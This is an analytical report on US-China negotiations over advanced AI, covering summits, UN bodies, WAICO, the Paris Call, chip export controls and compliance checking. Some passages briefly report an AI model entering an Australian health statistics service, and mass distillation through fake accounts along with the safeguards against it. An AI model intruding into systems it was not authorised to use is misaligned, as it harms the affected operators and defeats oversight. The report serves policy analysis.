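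These versions would permit different things. If a general approved a week of drone strikes and the drones then chose every target themselves, the last version would allow it because a human was involved in launching the operation. The first would forbid it because no human took part in the individual decisions. The first would also forbid a ship's automatic defences from firing at an incoming missile unless a sailor approved each shot, which neither navy is likely to accept. "Major" also needs a definition, since a country might consider its automated cyber response minor even if the country that lost electricity as a result considered it major.

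Human involvement may offer little protection. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) retells a CNN report that, in the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The American military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Because people were involved throughout, a pledge of human control would rule out such a case only if it specified what the humans must check and how much time they must have to check it.

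Jiang therefore wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy. Their starting positions differ widely. In a 2012 directive, the Pentagon asked for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves much to the commander's discretion. In a 2018 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, China defined such weapons so narrowly that one with an off switch would not count.

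Xi's reported remarks in Shenzhen were too general to confirm Bessent's account. The line Lonergan quotes from China's summary of the September summit, "AI must be kept under human control", is no more specific. Until Beijing publishes its own version of the understanding, Washington would find it hard to accuse China of breaking it.

Even if governments agreed on a text, compliance would be difficult to check. A drone that waits for a person's approval looks the same from a satellite as one that doesn't, and a software update could remove the need for approval overnight. After a strike, the attacker could produce a log showing that an officer had approved it, and the victim would have no way to tell whether the log was genuine. Kimmel describes a similar problem with the 2015 promise by the United States and China not to steal trade secrets online to benefit their companies. Compliance depended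 on each government's intent, and neither trusted the other to judge that.

The temptation to cheat is also greater than with nuclear weapons. Waiting for a person takes time, and a military that expects its rival's machines to act in seconds will want its own to do the same. Each side's willingness to keep humans involved will depend partly on how much it thinks they slow its forces, although AsiaOne reports that Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

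## Summits, the United Nations and rival organisations

The incident channel and the Shenzhen understanding cover only the United States and China, but AI incidents also affect other countries, as when an OpenAI model entered an Australian health statistics service in June 2026. Several wider forums give other governments a say over advanced AI, but none of those described below can stop a company from training or releasing a model.

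| Forum | Who takes part | What it can decide | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits (since 2023) | Governments and companies that the host invites | Non-binding declarations | Signed in 2023 and 2026, refused in 2025 | Signed in 2023, 2025 and 2026 |
| Network of AI safety institutes (2024) | Ten founding members | Shared testing methods | Founder | Not a founder |
| UN scientific panel (2026) | 40 experts | Reports on the evidence | Voted against appointing them | Voted for |
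| UN Global Dialogue (2026) | All UN members, with companies and researchers | Nothing binding | Opposes global governance of AI | Wants the UN at the centre |
| WAICO (2026) | At least 37 signatory countries | Decisions of its own Council | Outside | Founder and host |
| Pax Silica (2025) | The United States and partner countries | Joint work on supply chains | Leader | Outside |
| Paris Call (2026) | Nine governments and nine companies on the later list | Voluntary commitments | Took part, did not sign | Did not sign |

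### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The declaration imposed no limits, so its main achievement was that both the United States and China signed it.

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced firmer promises, though from companies rather than governments. Sixteen developers, including China's Z.ai, promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable and to hold back any model they could not keep below it. Each company sets its own level, so two companies can release very different models and both keep the promise. China's government attended but did not sign the ministers' statement.

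France's AI Action Summit in February 2025 shifted the focus towards investment and access. About 60 countries, including China, signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused. A year later, in New Delhi, more than 80 countries, including both the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told that meeting that "trust is strained, and technological rivalry is growing" (LatestLY, 2026). Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027.

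The summits' weakness is that each host chooses the theme and the guests, and no permanent staff check whether participants keep their promises. They are still useful for getting the United States and China to sign the same text, but the texts both have signed there required almost nothing.

### A shared report and a network of testers

The Bletchley summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, whose categories of risk Xiao uses in her proposals. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and about 100 experts contribute, along with advisers nominated by some 30 countries and several international bodies. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. The report reviews the evidence and leaves policy to governments. China backed the 2026 edition, but the United States declined to. The report can still help American negotiators, who need an agreed description of a risk more than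 their government's endorsement of the report.

In 2024, Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which connects government testing centres. Its members run joint tests to find out why their results differ. Two centres can get different scores for the same model's hacking skill because one gave it more time or better tools. A treaty that relied on such scores would soon face this problem.

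Most of these bodies have since dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. In December 2025 the network was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network.

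China was not a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), developed separately. American and Chinese testers could therefore both work carefully and still produce results that the other side can't interpret. Inviting Chinese testers to join one of the network's exercises, on a model whose weights are already public, would take little effort and expose no secrets.

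### The United Nations

At Bletchley Park, Guterres argued that oversight of AI should rest on the UN Charter, according to Northeast Herald's *At UK's AI Summit, Antonio Guterres says risks outweigh rewards* (2023). UN members took a first step in September 2024 with the Global Digital Compact. Guterres, in *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting*, called it the first universal agreement on AI governance. The compact led to two new bodies, one for science and one for policy.

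The scientific panel has 40 members from around the world. Its co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, joined Guterres in New York on 1 July 2026 to launch its preliminary report (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). The panel warned that AI could do "catastrophic harm", either by itself or through deliberate misuse, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. Much of this overlaps with the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also leads. The UN panel's advantage is its mandate from the General Assembly, where every country has a vote. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing its members.

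The policy body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups took part, and the Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, according to United Nations in India's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. Guterres told delegates in Geneva that "safety travels with the technology" once countries agree on tests, ways to measure risk and who is responsible. The Dialogue can encourage such agreement but has no authority to require it.

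On 23 November, at the close of a Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados, Guterres called on member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year and to put independent oversight in place. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted credible ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. He suggested that countries begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

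The timetable looks very optimistic. The UN took more than 21 months to get from the Digital Compact to the first meeting of the Dialogue, which makes no decisions. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, as The Munich Eye's *Antonio Guterres urges AI risk framework within a year at Barbados summit* notes, so his successor will have to do the persuading. Days before the Barbados summit, Trump told the APEC meeting in Shenzhen that he would block any "globalist regulation" of AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit*.

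The General Assembly could adopt a framework by majority vote over American objections, because no country has a veto there. But its resolutions on such matters are not binding, so the United States could ignore the result. A framework limited to a shared list of risks and a voluntary format for incident reports is possible within a year. Independent oversight of American laboratories in that time would require Trump to change his mind.

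Many governments at the Barbados summit also wanted an agreement to widen access to AI. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. According to Xinhua, participants urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control and proposed shared regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run AI, to give poorer countries a basic level of computing power. These aims could conflict, since spreading chips more widely would create more sites to inspect. They could also form a bargain in which countries accept safety rules in return for access to computing power.

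### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has built an organisation around that demand for access. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025 (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025), and on 16 July 2026 representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Ten of the founders are African and 12 are Asian, and the others include Russia, Serbia, Brazil and Cuba (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, had signed by the end of July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

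The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation, separate from the UN but following the purposes of the UN Charter. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), it is meant to promote cooperation and global governance, and to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The ministry's summary does not mention inspections or limits on models. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists wider access to AI technologies and services among the objectives, alongside promoting safe and ethical AI.

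WAICO's Council of member states makes decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) adds that the Council can admit observers, which would let a country follow the work without joining. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that two-thirds of the members make a quorum and that the Council must try to reach consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can carry a decision.

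With 29 members, the quorum would be 20. If all 20 voted, 14 could carry a decision, or 13 by Magliveras's count. But the agreement enters into force after only three countries ratify it, and with three members the quorum would be two. China and one partner could then make decisions without the third, and could settle the rules of procedure before most of the founders had a vote. Beijing may not intend to do this, since it wants a large membership and would gain little by annoying the countries it has just recruited. The low ratification threshold lets WAICO start work quickly but gives the earliest members unusual influence.

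### Are WAICO and Pax Silica rival blocs?

The State Department launched Pax Silica, an American-led grouping, in December 2025. It covers the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy through chip factories to data centres. Its early signatories included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia, and India joined during the New Delhi summit. One of its main promoters is Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official who previously sat on the congressional commission that recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI.

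Li proposed WAICO about five months before Pax Silica existed, so it can't have begun as a response to Pax Silica, although Xiao says some people in Washington see it as one. American policy may still have made Beijing hurry and made some countries more willing to sign.

The founders of WAICO and Pax Silica describe them in friendlier terms. Xi presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South, and Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, predicted that it could become a leading institution in shaping AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 governance initiative. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that Beijing welcomes all parties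 to join. The State Department presents Pax Silica as a partnership among trusted countries that want to stop depending on suppliers who could use that dependence against them.

Pax Silica's members mostly make, finance or house chips, whereas most of WAICO's members want to use AI and have little of the hardware. The two groupings therefore serve different purposes, and a country could reasonably want both American chips and a vote in WAICO. The rivalry would become real if membership of one carried a penalty in the other, for example if Washington refused chips to countries that had joined WAICO, or if WAICO adopted technical standards that American models could not meet.

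For an agreement on dangerous AI, the more serious problem is that neither grouping includes both the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. WAICO is therefore a poor place to negotiate such an agreement, though it might help Beijing bring dozens of governments into one it had already made with Washington.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron brought governments and AI companies into the same meeting and asked both to sign the Paris Call. The first signatories were six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

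The declaration stayed open for new endorsements. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, also lists Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. It lists nine companies, but not Japan's Sakana AI.

The signatories made three groups of commitments. They will work on a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publish their non-sensitive test results in a standard format so that others can compare them. Developers will disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and build ways to shut a model down, including during training and internal use. Governments and companies will share information about serious incidents and give whistleblowers a confidential channel.

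Several of these promises are weaker than they look. Developers agreed to support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the text doesn't specify who judges that. The declaration sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks teeth. The shutdown promise covers only operations within a developer's control, so it doesn't cover other people's copies of an open-weight model. On incidents, the signatories recognised the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" but did not agree to set one up.

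The most demanding sentence commits the signatories to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. For OpenAI and Anthropic, those would presumably be American authorities. The US government has not signed and prefers voluntary arrangements, so it may never set the standards that the companies have promised to follow.

The signatories' own copies of the text also differ in one word, "verification". Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes it among the matters on which signatories want immediate results, but the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) leaves it out. This may only reflect a late edit, but it suggests that the governments had not thought very hard about how anyone would check their promises.

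The Paris Call still has one advantage over the other forums, because several of the companies that build the most capable models signed it. If they publish comparable test results, outsiders could learn more from those than from another declaration between governments. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that Britain now wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, which would put them before the United States and China again.

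### Three routes to a wider agreement

Governments that want something stronger could work through the UN, form a group that others join later, or wait for the United States and China to reach a deal that others adopt. One test case for comparing these options is a modest rule requiring every government to report a serious loss of control over an AI system within three days.

At the UN, 193 countries would have to agree on what counts as a "serious" incident. A poor country with no AI industry would have the same vote as the United States, so the resulting rule would have more legitimacy than one agreed by any smaller group, and in principle it would apply everywhere. But agreement would take longer, and the rule would probably be weaker, because negotiators who want everyone to sign have to satisfy the most reluctant countries. If they went ahead without the United States, the rule would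 not cover most of the laboratories where such an incident is likely to begin.

In theory, the Security Council offers a faster route to binding rules on AI, because it can impose obligations on every UN member. It held a meeting on AI in September 2026. But the United States and China each have a veto, as do Russia, Britain and France, so a binding decision would first need an agreement between Washington and Beijing.

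A club can move much faster. The Paris signatories already agree on the aim and need nobody else's permission, so they could write the three-day rule by next summer, and they could also make it binding. A regional body can produce a treaty with a wider reach, as the Council of Europe (2024) did when it opened a convention on AI and human rights that countries outside Europe can sign. However, parties to that convention do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, which suggests that such treaties attract signatures by allowing exemptions.

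A club would struggle to get the important holdouts to join. The parties to the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer partly solved this problem by restricting trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. An AI club could similarly refuse to buy models whose developers do not report incidents. This might work on Google or Meta, which want European and Japanese customers, but it would be less likely to work on the US and Chinese governments, which might see it as a trade barrier and retaliate. A club led by the United States would have far more leverage over companies, but the Chinese government would probably see it as a means of containing China.

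A US-China bargain needs the fewest signatures and covers nearly all the leading developers from the start. The two governments are already supposed to be defining what counts as an incident for their bilateral channel, and they could add a three-day rule to the same document. But Australia would have no right to a warning, even if an American model had entered an Australian system. Mottley and Guterres would also object in principle. Guterres said in July that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

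Nuclear diplomacy is a useful precedent for asking other countries to adopt a US-China text. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of a non-proliferation treaty, and it opened for signature less than a year later. In return for accepting it, countries without nuclear weapons obtained a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament negotiations, and most of them eventually joined. India refused, and tested a nuclear device in 1974. Countries asked to adopt a US-China text on AI would probably ask for concessions too, and the computing pools proposed in Barbados are a good guide to what they would want.

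Talks between the United States and China have the strongest case on coverage, because an agreement that left out either country would leave a large part of the danger untouched. They are also the most fragile route, because they depend on two leaders who may fall out over tariffs or Taiwan. Work through a club of countries or the UN can go ahead in the meantime. A club can develop definitions, reporting forms and test methods that the two governments could later adopt, and the UN can let other countries join on terms they helped to write. If Washington and Beijing never agree, the club's standards would at least bind its own members.

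### States with chips and data centres

A few other countries could make any of these routes much stronger or weaker. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the leading AI chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory they use. These companies' records could show where machines and chips have gone, and refusing to sell to a country that broke the rules would be a serious punishment.

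Taiwan makes the most important component, chips, but it is not a UN member, so it would have no seat in negotiations there. Beijing would also resist any arrangement that treated Taiwan as a state. A club of countries could deal with TSMC as a company, much as the Paris Call deals with OpenAI, or rely on its members' export laws. In a bilateral bargain, Washington would have to speak for Taiwan's chip industry without full authority over it, and Taiwan is the subject on which Beijing is least flexible.

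Countries that host data centres matter because, if the United States and China limited large training runs at home, a company could rent computers in the Gulf or Southeast Asia instead. Inspectors would need the host government's permission to enter, and the host might fear losing investment to a neighbour with looser rules. Hosts would therefore want the same rules to apply to all of them at once. A US-China agreement to limit training would need to include the main hosts from the start, because any that joined later could attract the forbidden work in the meantime.

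## Chips, export controls and what each side could trade

Chinese companies have been renting American chips in overseas data centres because they can't easily buy them at home. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department moved to stop this. Access to chips may be Washington's most valuable offer in a bargain over AI. Beijing could also make concessions, some easier to withdraw than others.

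### What each side holds

The United States has the leading models and the largest cloud companies, and it designs the best AI chips. China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in motors, magnets and electronics. When it began requiring export licences for several of them in 2025, foreign carmakers soon ran short of magnets. China also has the strongest open-weight models. Wang Lingyi (王零壹, 2026) cites Hugging Face figures showing that Chinese open models made up about 41% of worldwide downloads over the past year.

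China also has leverage because it can refuse to join an agreement, and this leverage grows as its models improve. If American companies stopped alone while Chinese ones were a few months behind, the American lead would last only those few months.

| Asset | Holder | What it could offer | Can the holder take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | United States | Licences for more or better chips | Not after delivery |
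| Cloud computing | United States | Licences to rent chips abroad | Yes, almost at once |
| Leading models | United States | Permission to use them | Yes, but not the answers already copied |
| Rare earths | China | A steady supply | Future shipments only |
| Open-weight models | China | Holding back dangerous ones | Yes, by publishing them |
| Domestic chip industry | China | Records of production and use | Future records only |
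| Participation | China | Accepting a shared limit | Yes, by leaving |

### How far behind China is

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares it with the first closed model to reach Kimi's score on a composite index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so China looks closer if the gap is measured on a release day than if it is measured a month later.

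Other measures give very different impressions. In the spring, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the distance between the top American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely". The remaining gap was 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). But Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) ("Chinese models all fall out of the top ten: has the US-China AI gap widened again?") reported that by 8 December no Chinese model was in the top ten on the index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The highest-ranked Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap had been 4 points.

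Part of that increase comes from a change in the test. Artificial Analysis now gives more weight to unpublished questions and complex agent tasks, which expose weaknesses in Chinese models. But the gap also grew from 12 points to 18 in just over a month, as the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1.

Older tests can hide a gap between the best models on each side, because their scores converge once both can answer nearly every question, even if one is much better at harder work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark is a product of its era, so using one set of tests for all models is a mistake.

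A large gap in test scores can also reflect a fairly short lag in time. In the British and American government tests of July 2026, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on hacking tasks, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Yet Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated that month that open models were only four to seven months behind in hacking. American models had made unusually large jumps in the spring, so a lag of a few months produced a large gap in scores. In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the lag had broadly held, with K3.1 Pro performing about as well as a model Anthropic released in June.

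The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that open-weight models were four months behind on average from January to May 2026, but its researcher Barry found a longer lag in hacking (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Wang judged in June that Chinese models had nearly caught up on short tasks but still lost track of information during long tasks that used many tools.

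All these estimates compare released models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. For a treaty, a gap measured in months is more useful than one measured in points because it suggests how long one side could stop before the other caught up. Most estimates from late 2026 put the gap at three to seven months.

### How the American controls work

Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to sell chips above a set level of performance to China. The rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, and separate controls restrict chipmaking machines. The best chip China can now buy under licence is the H200, which AsiaOne describes as Nvidia's second tier.

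Chinese companies could get around these rules by renting computers in countries such as Malaysia, because renting doesn't involve importing chips. The November rule closes much of this gap, as *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) explains. Suppliers now need a licence for any data centre worldwide that serves companies headquartered in China, if its computing power exceeds 12 million units of "aggregate TPP". A chip's TPP is its speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H200s, far fewer than developers use to train frontier models.

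The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. Data centres that already had Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027, 90 days, to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. Suppliers must also find out whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls their customers, even indirectly, according to Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

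The bureau said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Bessent therefore has more influence over chip policy than the Treasury's formal role suggests, and he might be able to bring export controls into a later round of the AI talks.

The rule could slow Chinese developers considerably. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to people familiar with the matter cited in a Reuters report, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, and the rule could delay the release until 2027. Meanwhile, it released GLM-5.4, which has a quarter as many parameters. Z.ai says a new design lets this model match much larger ones,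 so the shortage may also be making Chinese developers more efficient.

### Small orders and smuggled chips

China has bought few of Nvidia's H200 chips. In July Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 (Reuters, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). Washington would allow each company up to 100,000, most of which must stay outside the mainland, according to James (*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

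In November Bessent attributed "a paucity of orders" to China's effort to build its own chips, though he thought China was "probably many years behind". Chinese companies still seem to want American chips. Moonshot worries about losing the chips it rents, which suggests that Chinese ones aren't good enough. But Beijing decides on imports case by case, so the small orders may not reflect what companies want. More H200 licences would therefore be a weak offer to the Chinese government, although ByteDance might welcome them.

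Smuggling is much harder to measure. In a 2025 report, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Court cases provide firmer evidence but cover fewer chips. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

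The biggest suspicions in 2026 concern Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and some of those chips may have gone to China. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November and the company reinstated him on the 23rd, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026). On 3 December he told a Senate hearing that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, PBS News reported. A Justice Department official said there was no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, according to Newsweek.

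Smuggling weakens export controls, and it would also weaken a treaty that relied on counting chips, because inspectors would not know where to find the smuggled ones.

### China's export controls

On 16 October 2026, China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

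One of the commerce ministry's stated aims was to prevent misuse. The draft could fill a gap in China's domestic rules by giving officials a way to stop a company from publishing a dangerous model's weights. It would also give Beijing controls it could relax in exchange for looser American ones. The easier terms for open-source exports suggest that Beijing does not intend to block many releases.

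### The dispute over copying

American companies accuse Chinese ones of copying their models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Developers often distil their own models, but Anthropic alleges that four Chinese companies distilled its Claude models without permission, using fake accounts. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, a Washington group concerned with technological competition, collects the allegations. They cover at least 44.8 million exchanges through about 49,000 accounts. Anthropic attributes more than 28.8 million of the exchanges to operators linked to Alibaba and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

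SCSP acknowledges that nobody has independently verified these figures, but other evidence suggests the practice is widespread. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, recruitment notices and other documents, and found that methods of using American models' output were becoming more sophisticated, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

It is less clear how much of China's progress depends on copying. SCSP accepts that Chinese engineers have made real advances and that benchmark scores can't separate these from the effects of distillation. A better test is to see what happens when copying becomes harder. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced new safeguards in October 2026, including one that stops users from altering a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning.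 The next month, Z.ai missed its target for GLM-5.5, and one person familiar with the matter partly blamed better safeguards against distillation. This is one anonymous account of one model, but if it is typical, a halt to American development would slow China too, and an agreed pause would be safer for Washington than a gap of a few months suggests.

Bessent said in July that the administration could impose sanctions if it found that foreign models were "stealing from US companies", as quoted in Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026). A Chinese trade researcher told the newspaper that such threats reflected a "technological hegemony mindset" and would complicate cooperation. Zhou reported that by mid-October the United States had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List, whose members need a licence to receive American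 technology, over distillation. Washington could still offer to drop the threat as part of a bargain, and would give up little by doing so.

### Does the American lead help?

Bessent has credited the American lead for the talks with Beijing. On this view, China negotiates because it is behind and would have less reason to if it caught up. A lead also gives American companies time to test their models without losing first place. But that time is short, since a six-week delay would use nearly half of a 93-day lead. Companies may also refuse to spend the time on safety if they fear their American competitors more than their Chinese ones.

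The history of the talks gives the argument about leverage only mixed support. According to SCSP's reading of Epoch AI's index, the gap was about 26 points in September 2023, two months before Biden and Xi agreed to hold AI talks. By January 2025 it had shrunk to about 3 points and the talks had lapsed, which fits Bessent's view. But the two governments agreed to resume talks in May 2026, soon after Stanford had found the gap almost closed, and the Trump administration had been the lukewarm side in the meantime. Washington's change of mind explains the revival at least as well as Chinese weakness does.

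Opponents of the controls argue that they convince Beijing that American talk of safety is about containing China. Chinese officials could easily draw that conclusion when Washington proposes cooperation on AI risks and cuts off access to rented chips in the same week. Analysts told CNA that the new restrictions could strain the fragile détente (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026). The controls also give China more reason to make its own chips. A chip designed, made and installed in China leaves no sales record with Nvidia or TSMC, so foreign inspectors would have less evidence to check.

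China was spending heavily on its chip industry years before the 2022 controls. When Washington allowed sales of the H200 chip, Beijing still limited imports. Looser American rules did not end China's push for self-sufficiency, though Beijing may already have decided that American supplies were unreliable.

The coming months should provide better evidence, because the United States has just tightened its controls and its lead is growing on at least one index. If the lead gives Washington leverage, Chinese negotiators should become more willing to settle details such as reporting deadlines. If the controls have mainly created suspicion, they are more likely to postpone meetings or turn discussions of accidents into arguments about chips. The Miami summit will be a poor test, since the leaders will also be bargaining over tariffs. Chinese chipmakers' spending plans would be more informative,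 because if they don't change when American rules loosen or tighten, the controls probably aren't driving them. On safety, researchers could check whether American companies test their models for longer when their lead is larger.

### Trading chips for monitoring

Some proposals would use access to chips as a reward for accepting safety rules. In the 2024 Lawfare essay *Chips for Peace*, Cullen O'Keefe proposed that the United States and its allies regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with countries that accept safety standards, and use their control over chips to stop others from undercutting those standards.

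In a US-China version, Washington might license a fixed number of chips for certain data centres in China. Monitors would check that the chips stayed there and were not used to train a forbidden system. If the results were satisfactory after three months, Washington would license the next shipment. It could offer access to American customers on the same terms.

Washington can't take the chips back once they've been shipped. Running at 40% of their peak speed, 100,000 H200s could perform 10^26 operations in about a month. Biden's 2023 order required companies to report training runs above that level. China could accept one large shipment, expel the monitors and train a powerful model before Washington could do much about it.

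Renting would reduce this risk because Washington could cut off access if monitors found a violation, which would give Beijing a continuing reason to comply. The November rule could provide the legal basis. It already requires licences for overseas data centres with Chinese customers, and officials could make a licence conditional on reports about what those customers train.

Beijing has spent years trying to end its dependence on suppliers that Washington can cut off. It would prefer to own the chips, or even better, the machines that make them, but American officials would be most reluctant to sell those machines.

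Beijing also has good reason to doubt American promises. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed for China, and in July it decided to allow them again. It also abandoned Biden's Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of chip limits that the government had never enforced. American officials would have their own doubts, because monitoring data centres full of American chips would reveal nothing about data centres that used only Chinese ones, and such a deal would cover less as Chinese chips improved.

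Both governments would face opposition at home. Johnson notes that American lawmakers consistently treat dominance in chips as a key advantage over China, and that some experts want tighter controls. The suspicions about Megaspeed make new sales harder to defend. In China, the internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain alleged security risks in the H20, including tracking and remote shutdown. A chip that reported its location to foreign monitors would do the kind of tracking the regulator was worried about.

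A small trial would be easier to defend in both capitals. Washington could license one overseas data centre for one Chinese company, with monitors present, while Beijing used its new export controls to hold back models that are unusually good at helping people make biological weapons. If either side broke its promise, the other could quickly end its part.

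## How compliance could be checked

A bargain that trades chips for monitoring works only if the monitors can tell whether a data centre has trained a forbidden system. They could not check a promise to "develop AI responsibly", because nobody could say exactly what would break it. Negotiators would have to turn it into claims about particular chips and models, such as these:

- No training run at this site used more than a set number of operations.
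- The model now on sale is the one that passed these tests.
- These chips only serve users, and nobody trains models on them.

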